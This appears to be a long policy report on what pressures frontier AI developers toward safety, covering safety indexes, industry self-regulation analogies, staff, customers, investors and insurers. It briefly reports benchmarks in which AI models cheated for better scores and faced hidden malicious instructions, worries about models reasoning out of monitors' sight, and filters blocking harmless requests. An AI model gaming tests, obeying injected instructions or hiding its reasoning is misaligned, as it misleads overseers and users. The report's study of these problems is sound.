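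Companies other than the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) received the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42 scored 90 percent on external audit for promising a yearly check that it complies with its framework. SaferAI says such results could mean that the leaders can learn from these companies, or that companies with weaker models can promise more because they face less pressure to follow through. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

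SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also counted system cards and research papers, so they can't be compared with the new ones. But xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost marks on several criteria. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside red-team tests of its safeguards, but it had dropped the commitment by August. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough, through further red-teaming. It now says it may update them "if deemed necessary".

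### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathers public documents, news reports, test results and survey answers. Its panel of experts then gives letter grades in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

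Comparing the July 2026 scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) gives some idea of whether the weaker companies are catching up.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
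| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 |

Grades are not improving, except at Meta. The eight companies graded in both editions fell from an average of 1.56 in December to 1.39 in July, and nearly all of the fall came from xAI and the three Chinese developers.

Some of that fall may come from changes in the index. The institute added two indicators, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use, and one new expert joined the panel. The new indicators could not have lowered xAI's grade for current harms, which was already an F. xAI also did not answer the survey, after answering it in the past. Its grades dropped most in information sharing, from C to D, and governance, from D to F, two domains where survey answers can fill gaps in the public record.

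Letter grades can also make small changes look large. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points, which moved it from a C+ to a C in the index's table, although the accompanying text still lists it as a C+.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− between the two editions, even though in the meantime it had dropped its most demanding promise, which was to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought dropping it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But reviewers also credited Anthropic for its detailed thresholds and for outside reviews of its Risk Reports.

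### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Transparency Index covers what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and what happens after its release. Its average score rose and then fell.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The team's own search |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
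| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, the team's search for six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from reviewers asking companies to submit reports. In response, the companies in that edition published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which was a real gain in openness.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the team rewrote the 100 indicators, as *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had said later editions would, and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies graded before also lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 14 for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral, but their new scores are based on different questions. The clearest evidence of a decline is a company no longer publishing information it once did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024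 but not in 2025.

The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, public comparison encourages companies to reach the average but not to exceed it, which is a much weaker effect than a race to the top.

IBM came first with 95 points, yet it has no published safety framework. A developer can be open about a model's data and energy use without publishing a plan for what to do if the model turns out to be dangerous.

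### Why Meta's grades differ

Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in SaferAI's evaluation and finished well behind it in the AI Safety Index.

| | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, overall | 21% | 20% |
| AI Safety Index, frameworks only, December 2025 | D+ | C+ |
| AI Safety Index, frameworks only, July 2026 | C− | C |
| AI Safety Index, overall, July 2026 | D+ | C |

SaferAI gave Meta the highest risk modelling score of any company, 41 percent, because Meta's framework describes specific threats, such as an AI system that breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help. Google DeepMind lost marks for vague wording.

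The AI Safety Index covers much more than a company's safety framework. Meta got a D− for current harms, where a reviewer cited its record on children's safety and a $375 million jury finding. For existential safety, Meta got an F and Google DeepMind got a D, helped by its safety research. For information sharing, Meta got a D+ and Google DeepMind got a B−.

This difference in scope explains most of the gap in the overall grades, but not the December 2025 row. SaferAI and the institute's panel were then grading much the same documents, and the institute had borrowed SaferAI's categories, but the panel still put Google DeepMind a full letter grade ahead. The panel had no fixed weights, so its members could decide that some strengths mattered more than others. A one-point lead in either assessment therefore means little.

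### Objections to the indexes

A company with good written safety policies can outscore one with better safety practices. SaferAI acknowledges that it may overrate a developer that ignores its own promises and underrate a careful one that publishes little. It argues that developers should make these commitments publicly, and that outsiders can't tell the two cases apart without independent audits. The Future of Life Institute also considers incidents and test results, but it can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true.

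Testing the models directly avoids some of this problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up whose co-founder hopes the benchmarks will set off a race to the top. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8 percent of tests, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8 percent. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions that attackers had hidden in material it was reading. A single grade for Google would hide that difference. The tests can't show whether a company would hold back a model that failed them.

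The graders' own views are a more serious problem for the AI Safety Index. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. The institute says in its defence that it chose independent experts without conflicts of interest to assign the grades. However, it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. SaferAI published a quotation and its reasoning for each of its 780 scores, which makes its judgements much easier to challenge.

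Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index did not suit its approach of letting users download and modify its models. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, replied that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey, which doesn't answer the objection. The Transparency Index is a better test because developers of open models tend to do well in it, and Mistral still finished in the bottom three.

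### A chemical industry programme without inspections

None of these graders can enter a company and check what its staff do. After disasters, the American chemical and nuclear industries both set up programmes to police themselves, but only the nuclear industry's included inspections from the start.

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the main US chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care and required every member to accept its principles and codes, which covered areas such as pollution and accident prevention. In the program's early years, members assessed their own progress without outside checks. The association seems not to have expelled any member for falling short.

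Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that factories must report, and covered about 3,600 plants owned by 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A company whose plants emitted less than the estimate counted as cleaner than its peers. King and Lenox then compared how fast members and non-members improved.

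Members improved no faster than non-members and, by some estimates, more slowly. They also tended to pollute more than other companies in the same line of business. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Jennifer Nash, 2003) later compared four trade-association programmes and found that a credible threat of expulsion attracted cleaner companies.

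Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found more mixed results in two 2013 papers that tried to account for which kinds of company join. They estimated that Responsible Care raised toxic pollution at members' plants by about 16 percent compared with similar plants, but cut the likelihood of accidents by about 70 percent. One possible reason is that an accident can wreck a company's own plant, while the harm from routine pollution falls mostly on its neighbours. If the same is true of AI, promises that nobody checks are most credible when breaking them would hurt the developer.

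The chemical association made outside certification compulsory in the 2000s.

### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced workers from other companies spends roughly two weeks inside each plant, watching how people work. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. The industry's insurer also considers them when setting premiums.

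Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how this worked. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was to blame, and its two top executives soon left. Rees argues that companies listened to INPO partly because the regulator backed it, and partly because an accident at any plant threatened them all.

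The evidence that INPO made plants safer is less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care. Emergency shutdowns became much less common in the 1980s and 1990s, but every nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and federal regulation became stricter over the same period. Inspections can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor vessel's lid, which neither INPO nor the regulator had caught.

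### How AI developers compare

AI developers are only starting to give outside evaluators access. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* notes that OpenAI now allows some form of embedded evaluator, and Hashim and colleagues report that the White House set a 31 December deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. The AI Safety Index's reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing of one model ended only after staff were already using it widely inside the company.

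Peer inspection would be harder to copy. In INPO's early years, most power companies sold electricity in separate territories, so an engineer inspecting another company's plant was not working for a direct rival. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and an inspector from a rival could learn valuable secrets. Independent evaluators are more realistic, as long as the developer cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

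Poor grades also have few consequences. A poor grade on any of the three indexes can embarrass a company, but it doesn't exclude the company from any group or stop it from releasing a model. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, which is a small sum for the largest companies.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Anthropic had the highest overall grade in the AI Safety Index, but that did not prevent the suspension. Unlike nuclear operators, AI developers do not yet have reason to expect that better safety practices will make a shutdown less likely.

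## Employees and customers as sources of pressure

A poor grade does a developer little harm, but losing its researchers or customers can harm it seriously. Relatively few people know how to train a frontier model, and most of them could find work at a rival. If enough of them care about safety, a developer that neglects it will struggle to keep up.

Researchers can choose an employer partly for its safety record, stay and object to what it does, or leave and say why in public. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that objections work because companies fear their staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", which would make hiring harder.

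Employees can also see some risks before anyone else. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders wanted to halt training, while others thought the companies could fix the problems. Customers could not have objected to the unreleased models because they had never used them.

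### Why researchers change employers

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured how many of each company's new staff stayed for two years. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports more recent figures from Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies.

| Company | Staff still there after two years | Technical hires per leaver | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
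|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | 1.32 |

The retention figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The hiring ratios are for 2025, except Google DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026.

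Anthropic leads in every column, as the race to the top would predict. But Google DeepMind kept almost as many of its new staff despite a much lower safety score, and four companies are too few to establish a pattern.

The number of hires per leaver also depends heavily on growth. A company that loses 10 percent of its staff in a year hires 16 people for each one who leaves if it grows by 150 percent, but only 3.5 if it grows by 25 percent. Zeki estimates that technical staff grew by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic, 97 percent at OpenAI and 27 percent at Google DeepMind.

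Growth explains only part of the gap. At those rates, the ratios imply that Anthropic lost about 7 percent of its technical staff in a year and OpenAI about 21 percent, though these estimates are rough because the growth rates cover several years and the ratios cover only one. Employees of a fast-growing company that has yet to list its shares also have a strong financial reason to stay, whatever its safety record.

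The reasons people gave for leaving Google DeepMind had little to do with safety. Five current and former employees told Nolan about large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Zeki's researchers also suspect that tighter limits on publishing research contributed. Of those who left in the past year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Meta's larger share than OpenAI's suggests that safety was not the main reason.

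Individual researchers' job moves are better evidence that safety matters to some of them. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, joined Anthropic in August, but Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* records that he left for a start-up, Thinking Machines, six months later.

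Even safety specialists weigh a company's safety record against other things when choosing where to work. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's former safety lead, also joined Thinking Machines. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), she left Thinking Machines citing her health and a wish for a more focused job, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI.

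Competition for staff therefore seems most likely to make companies offer what researchers notice in their own work, such as computing power for safety research and freedom to publish. It gives a company much less reason to delay a model, since a delay could reduce the value of the shares that attracted many of its staff.

### Three open letters

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies responsible, as The Hill reported. A month earlier, Vox had revealed that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI soon dropped that condition.

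AI for Less Suffering lists the letter's four requests:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risk
- an anonymous way to report concerns
- a culture that allows criticism to regulators and the public
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

Companies adopted some of these protections. In October 2024, Anthropic's second Responsible Scaling Policy ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns, and OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. Neither company gave its staff the last protection, which would have meant losing control over its secrets.

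The second letter came in February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. In it, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees supported limits on such uses and wrote that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This is the problem in an assurance game. OpenAI still made a deal with the Pentagon.

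The third and largest letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask for a pause. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

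The number of signatories grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,386 by October. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, a signatory, guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab employees. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

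So many managers supported the letter that it was barely a protest against management. It was also much easier for a company to support than the 2024 letter, because it asked the government to act and required nothing of employers. Even so, 267 of the first day's signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026).

The signatories also disagreed about what should happen next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments they left on the letter's website. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Schulman wanted companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter is good evidence that many people at rival companies would like the option of slowing down together, but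 weaker evidence that they would accept any particular way of doing it. Several companies slowed some of their work in the following months, though they also had serious incidents to respond to.

### What limits employees' power

Employees can force an AI developer to change course, but they may do it to protect their shares. The clearest example of their power had little to do with safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many of the employees had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion.

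Confidentiality is the other main limit. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Wang, who made their dismissals public a week later. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. He and Balesni said the company told them they were fired for how they dealt with outside safety groups. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had asked the company to remove it.

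OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three fired employees had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company did not say publicly what else they had done.

According to a Wall Street Journal account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Security staff asked to see their phones and found that some of their chats with him used disappearing messages. The three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies passing any to the press.

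Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence is confidential. The researchers were worried about new designs that would let models reason without writing their thoughts down, which would make them harder to monitor. But a model's design is also one of a developer's most valuable secrets, so whichever account is right, staff can hardly discuss this danger with outsiders without coming close to breaking the rules. Anthropic's agreement to give METR employee-like access also excludes model architectures.

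Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. He is an interested party, but his claim is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because staff who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure what is safe to say. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the case to cut off METR. OpenAI has since run a pilot with evaluators from METR and Redwood inside the company, although METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

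### Whether departures weaken the company left behind

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines. The organisation then loses the members most likely to demand improvement. A safety researcher who resigns may leave behind colleagues who object less.

OpenAI's history fits this pattern. It disbanded Leike's team when he left in May 2024, and its "AGI Readiness" team that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. According to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*, Brundage wanted to be less biased and thought he could achieve more outside the company. OpenAI still has the second-highest score in the AI Safety Index, so these losses did not destroy its published practices, but the index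 cannot measure what the people who left would have objected to in meetings.

However, a departure can put pressure on the whole industry. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 with a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. Within days, Amodei and Altman called for slower development. Their companies had already endorsed the July letter, and METR had just published its report on the Hugging Face hack, so Coxon probably affected the timing of their statements more than their views. According to KSL, some critics thought the executives were trying to please investors and voters.

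*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had also resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings that February. Those resignations did not draw a comparable response. One difference is that senior staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). A company can more easily dismiss one former employee as disgruntled than people it still depends on.

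### What customers can judge

A business soon notices if a model invents facts, goes offline or deletes company files. It also has good reason to avoid a model that cheats on tasks, since work that only looks finished is useless. Customers therefore reward some safety research, including work on agents that exceed their instructions.

Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe. Suppose a safeguard reduces the yearly chance of a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth $1 billion a year to society, but only $100 to a customer who would suffer $10,000 of that damage. That customer also can't secure the benefit by switching to a safer developer, because the less safe model will still be available to everyone else. Biological-weapons filters may even put some customers off by blocking harmless requests.

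In their formal purchasing requirements, large companies commonly ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines the supplier's controls over customers' data, and for a promise not to train models on that data. Some also look for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that was published in December 2023. Amazon's cloud division announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025.

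The AI standard requires an organisation to assess risks, including effects on people outside it, and to assign responsibility for them. It does not set a capability threshold or require a developer to withhold a dangerous model. Procurement is a good way to spread audits, records and data security, but a supplier can pass these checks without any plan for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

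### The rush to Claude

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It lost its contract on 27 February, and OpenAI announced its own deal. The next day, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

Sensor Tower (2026) estimated that US users uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often that day as the day before. On 2 March, Claude had about 149,000 US downloads and ChatGPT about 124,000, according to Appfigures estimates in AI News Hub's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention* (2026).

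The boycott was small compared with ChatGPT's total use. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026), organisers claimed by 5 March that 1.5 million people had pledged to delete the app, which had 900 million weekly users. That is one pledge for every 600 users. These counts also cover only about a week, which is too short to show whether people who downloaded Claude kept using it.

Claude was already growing before it lost the contract. It had risen from 131st place in the US App Store at the end of January to the top 20 for much of February, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026). Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl that month.

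ChatGPT was also losing market share, mostly to developers that score lower than OpenAI in the AI Safety Index. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market fell by 24 percentage points in the year to January 2026. Google's Gemini gained about 10 points over that period and xAI's Grok nearly 14, according to Fortune (2026).

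People who switched to Claude in the last days of February may have supported Anthropic's limits on military use, disliked President Trump, who had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", or seen Claude in the news. Concern about catastrophic risk is a less likely reason, because on 24 February, four days before Claude reached first place, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Customers rewarded a refusal that was easy to understand and had a well-known opponent, but the change to a long policy document had no visible effect on downloads.

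The government, also a customer, punished Anthropic for the same refusal. On 5 March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology within six months. According to Skila AI, the State Department began switching to OpenAI and some defence companies dropped Claude. A rival deciding whether to copy Anthropic's limits had to weigh a possibly temporary surge in downloads against the loss of federal business.

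## Investors and insurers as sources of pressure

A surge in downloads or a lost contract also changes the value of a developer's shares. Investors might therefore reward safety practices that protect future profits, even if customers never notice them.

Investors have financial reasons both to want caution and to oppose it. Carelessness can lead to lawsuits, lost sales after an incident and costly new regulation, but delaying a release to be careful postpones revenue.

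Suppose a company worth $1 trillion delays its next model by six weeks, and this postpones all its future profits by the same amount. If investors discount future profits at 10 percent a year, the delay costs them about 1.1 percent of the company's value, or $11 billion. Suppose the extra safety work also cuts the chance of an incident that would destroy 30 percent of that value by four percentage points. That reduction is worth 1.2 percent, or $12 billion, slightly more than the delay costs. The delay would no longer be worthwhile if a rival used the six weeks to win customers who never came back.

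This calculation includes only the company's own losses. Harm to other people lowers the share price only if the company has to pay for it, or if customers or governments react.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO) on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The offering raised a record $93.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

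The prospectus warns of each of these costs. Anthropic could face lawsuits over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It could also lose customers and revenue if its models are misused, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026), and many of those customers have no long-term contract. Anthropic might also have to withdraw or retrain a released model "at significant expense", a phrase quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

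Caution also carries a political risk. Anthropic warns that its public positions on safety could provoke a backlash or "disproportionate regulatory action", according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. The risk was already real, since the Pentagon had barred the company as a supplier.

A long list of dangers in an IPO filing is weak evidence that a company is careful, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue. The filing's passages on money are more useful. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that in a September draft, Anthropic described the returns on safety spending as unclear but said it believed "the market will reward" trustworthy and secure systems. Anthropic also tied its revenue to new models and called a "continuous and overlapping cadence"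 of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. It did not disclose how much it spends on safety research, so investors can't tell whether that spending pays off.

Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it had held up the training of a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But it warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the text that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but would slow development only if the whole industry did. He also thinks the company played down its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business.

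Sales pressure was visible before the prospectus. When both companies released models in early September, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic, which was closer to listing, advertised that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). More precise filters could achieve this reduction without letting dangerous requests through more often, so the figure doesn't prove that Anthropic lowered its standards, but it suggests that Anthropic thought strict filters hurt sales.

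### Who can hold back a model

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) explains that the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, even if it hurts shareholders. OpenAI's charter goes further on paper, requiring its board to consider only the mission on safety and security questions.

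Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control one share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that public shareholders can therefore never outvote them.

The main check on Anthropic's founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees vote a special share that gives them no financial stake. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three of the board's seven directors, and shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are likely to control must agree, so the trust can't count on a majority if it wants to stop a release that the founders support.

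The founders can therefore delay a model without fear that shareholders will replace them. Shareholders who want more caution cannot replace them either, but they can sell their shares. A lower share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the value of its employees' shares.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposes that investors ask whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. Anthropic's computing contracts make this a hard test, because they total roughly $500 billion by the Los Angeles Times' count and the company must pay most of that whether or not it uses the computers. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it can easily afford a delay of weeks, but a long halt in growth would be much harder to afford.

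A stock market listing gives outsiders more information about a company. US law makes the company liable for materially false statements in its prospectus, so an untrue claim about safety could lead to a shareholder lawsuit. This gives the company a reason to describe its safety practices accurately, but not to make them stricter.

### How investors received the November delay

Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 on the first day and had fallen below $83 by 24 November, amid a wider fall in technology shares. On 30 November the company announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

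Other things happened that day, so this was not necessarily a reward for caution. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German market report, notes that the shares joined the MSCI global indexes, traders speculated that November revenue had beaten expectations, and the press reported that Anthropic would soon make an announcement about encryption. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it. The price had also climbed 24 percent between its low on the previous Wednesday and Friday's close, before the announcement.

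The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. A company's value would increase by 15.9 percent if investors had seen a 14 percent chance of it becoming worthless and that chance then vanished. Six weeks of extra safety work could hardly have removed a risk that large. Some buyers may have thought that a cautious company would fare better with regulators. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) mentions this explanation but warns that outsiders can't tell what moved the price.

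It is safer to conclude that a short delay did not frighten investors. In September, some existing investors had indicated that slower releases would not hurt near-term earnings because demand for the current models was so strong, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*. They might feel differently about a delay that let a rival overtake Anthropic. In The Business Times' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, a PitchBook analyst calls the company's growth plan "largely priced in", which leaves little room for disappointment.

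### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own IPO in June 2026. By late September, Altman had signalled that the company would not go ahead with the listing amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI has since indicated that it may list in 2027.

The safety explanation is plausible, since OpenAI shelved a model that same week after poor results in safety tests. Had it gone ahead, it would have had to describe the problem to investors while asking them for money. But OpenAI was also seeking private funding at a valuation above $1.2 trillion, so it could wait much more easily than a company that needed the stock market's money. The postponement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of finance.

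### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders of listed technology companies can also propose resolutions, which are usually advisory. In December 2023, about 21 percent of votes at Microsoft supported requesting a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. Two months later, about 38 percent at Apple supported requesting a report on how the company uses AI. Similar misinformation proposals at Alphabet and Meta each won less than 20 percent in 2024. Founders control most of the votes at both companies, so these totals understate support among other shareholders.

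All four proposals failed. They asked for reports, not for a capability threshold or a promise to withhold a dangerous model. A large minority vote can still embarrass management into publishing more. Avoiding such votes became easier for companies in November 2025, when Securities and Exchange Commission staff said that for the coming season they would stop reviewing most requests to leave proposals off the ballot.

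### How an insurer could reward safeguards

An insurer has a direct interest in preventing accidents, because it pays for them. It can charge a careful customer a lower premium or refuse to cover a customer that fails an audit. It can also cap its payouts and exclude some kinds of loss. An insurer that covers several developers can require the same safety practice of all of them, which might help the practice spread.

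In this illustration, a developer has a policy with a $100 million limit and faces two possible losses. The insurer adds a 50 percent loading to its expected payout to cover expenses, profit and the risk that its estimate is wrong.

| | Ordinary accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Chance per year | 2% | 0.1% |
| Expected yearly loss | $2 million | $10 million |
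| Part the insurer expects to pay | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Part outside the policy | None | $9.9 million |
| Yearly premium | $3 million | $150,000 |
| Saving if safeguards halve the chance | $1.5 million | $75,000 |

For the ordinary accident, the developer should adopt audited safeguards if they cost less than $1.5 million a year. Halving the chance of the catastrophe prevents $5 million of expected harm a year but saves the developer only $75,000 in premiums. The insurer has no reason to demand safeguards against the $9.9 million outside the policy, because someone else will bear that loss.

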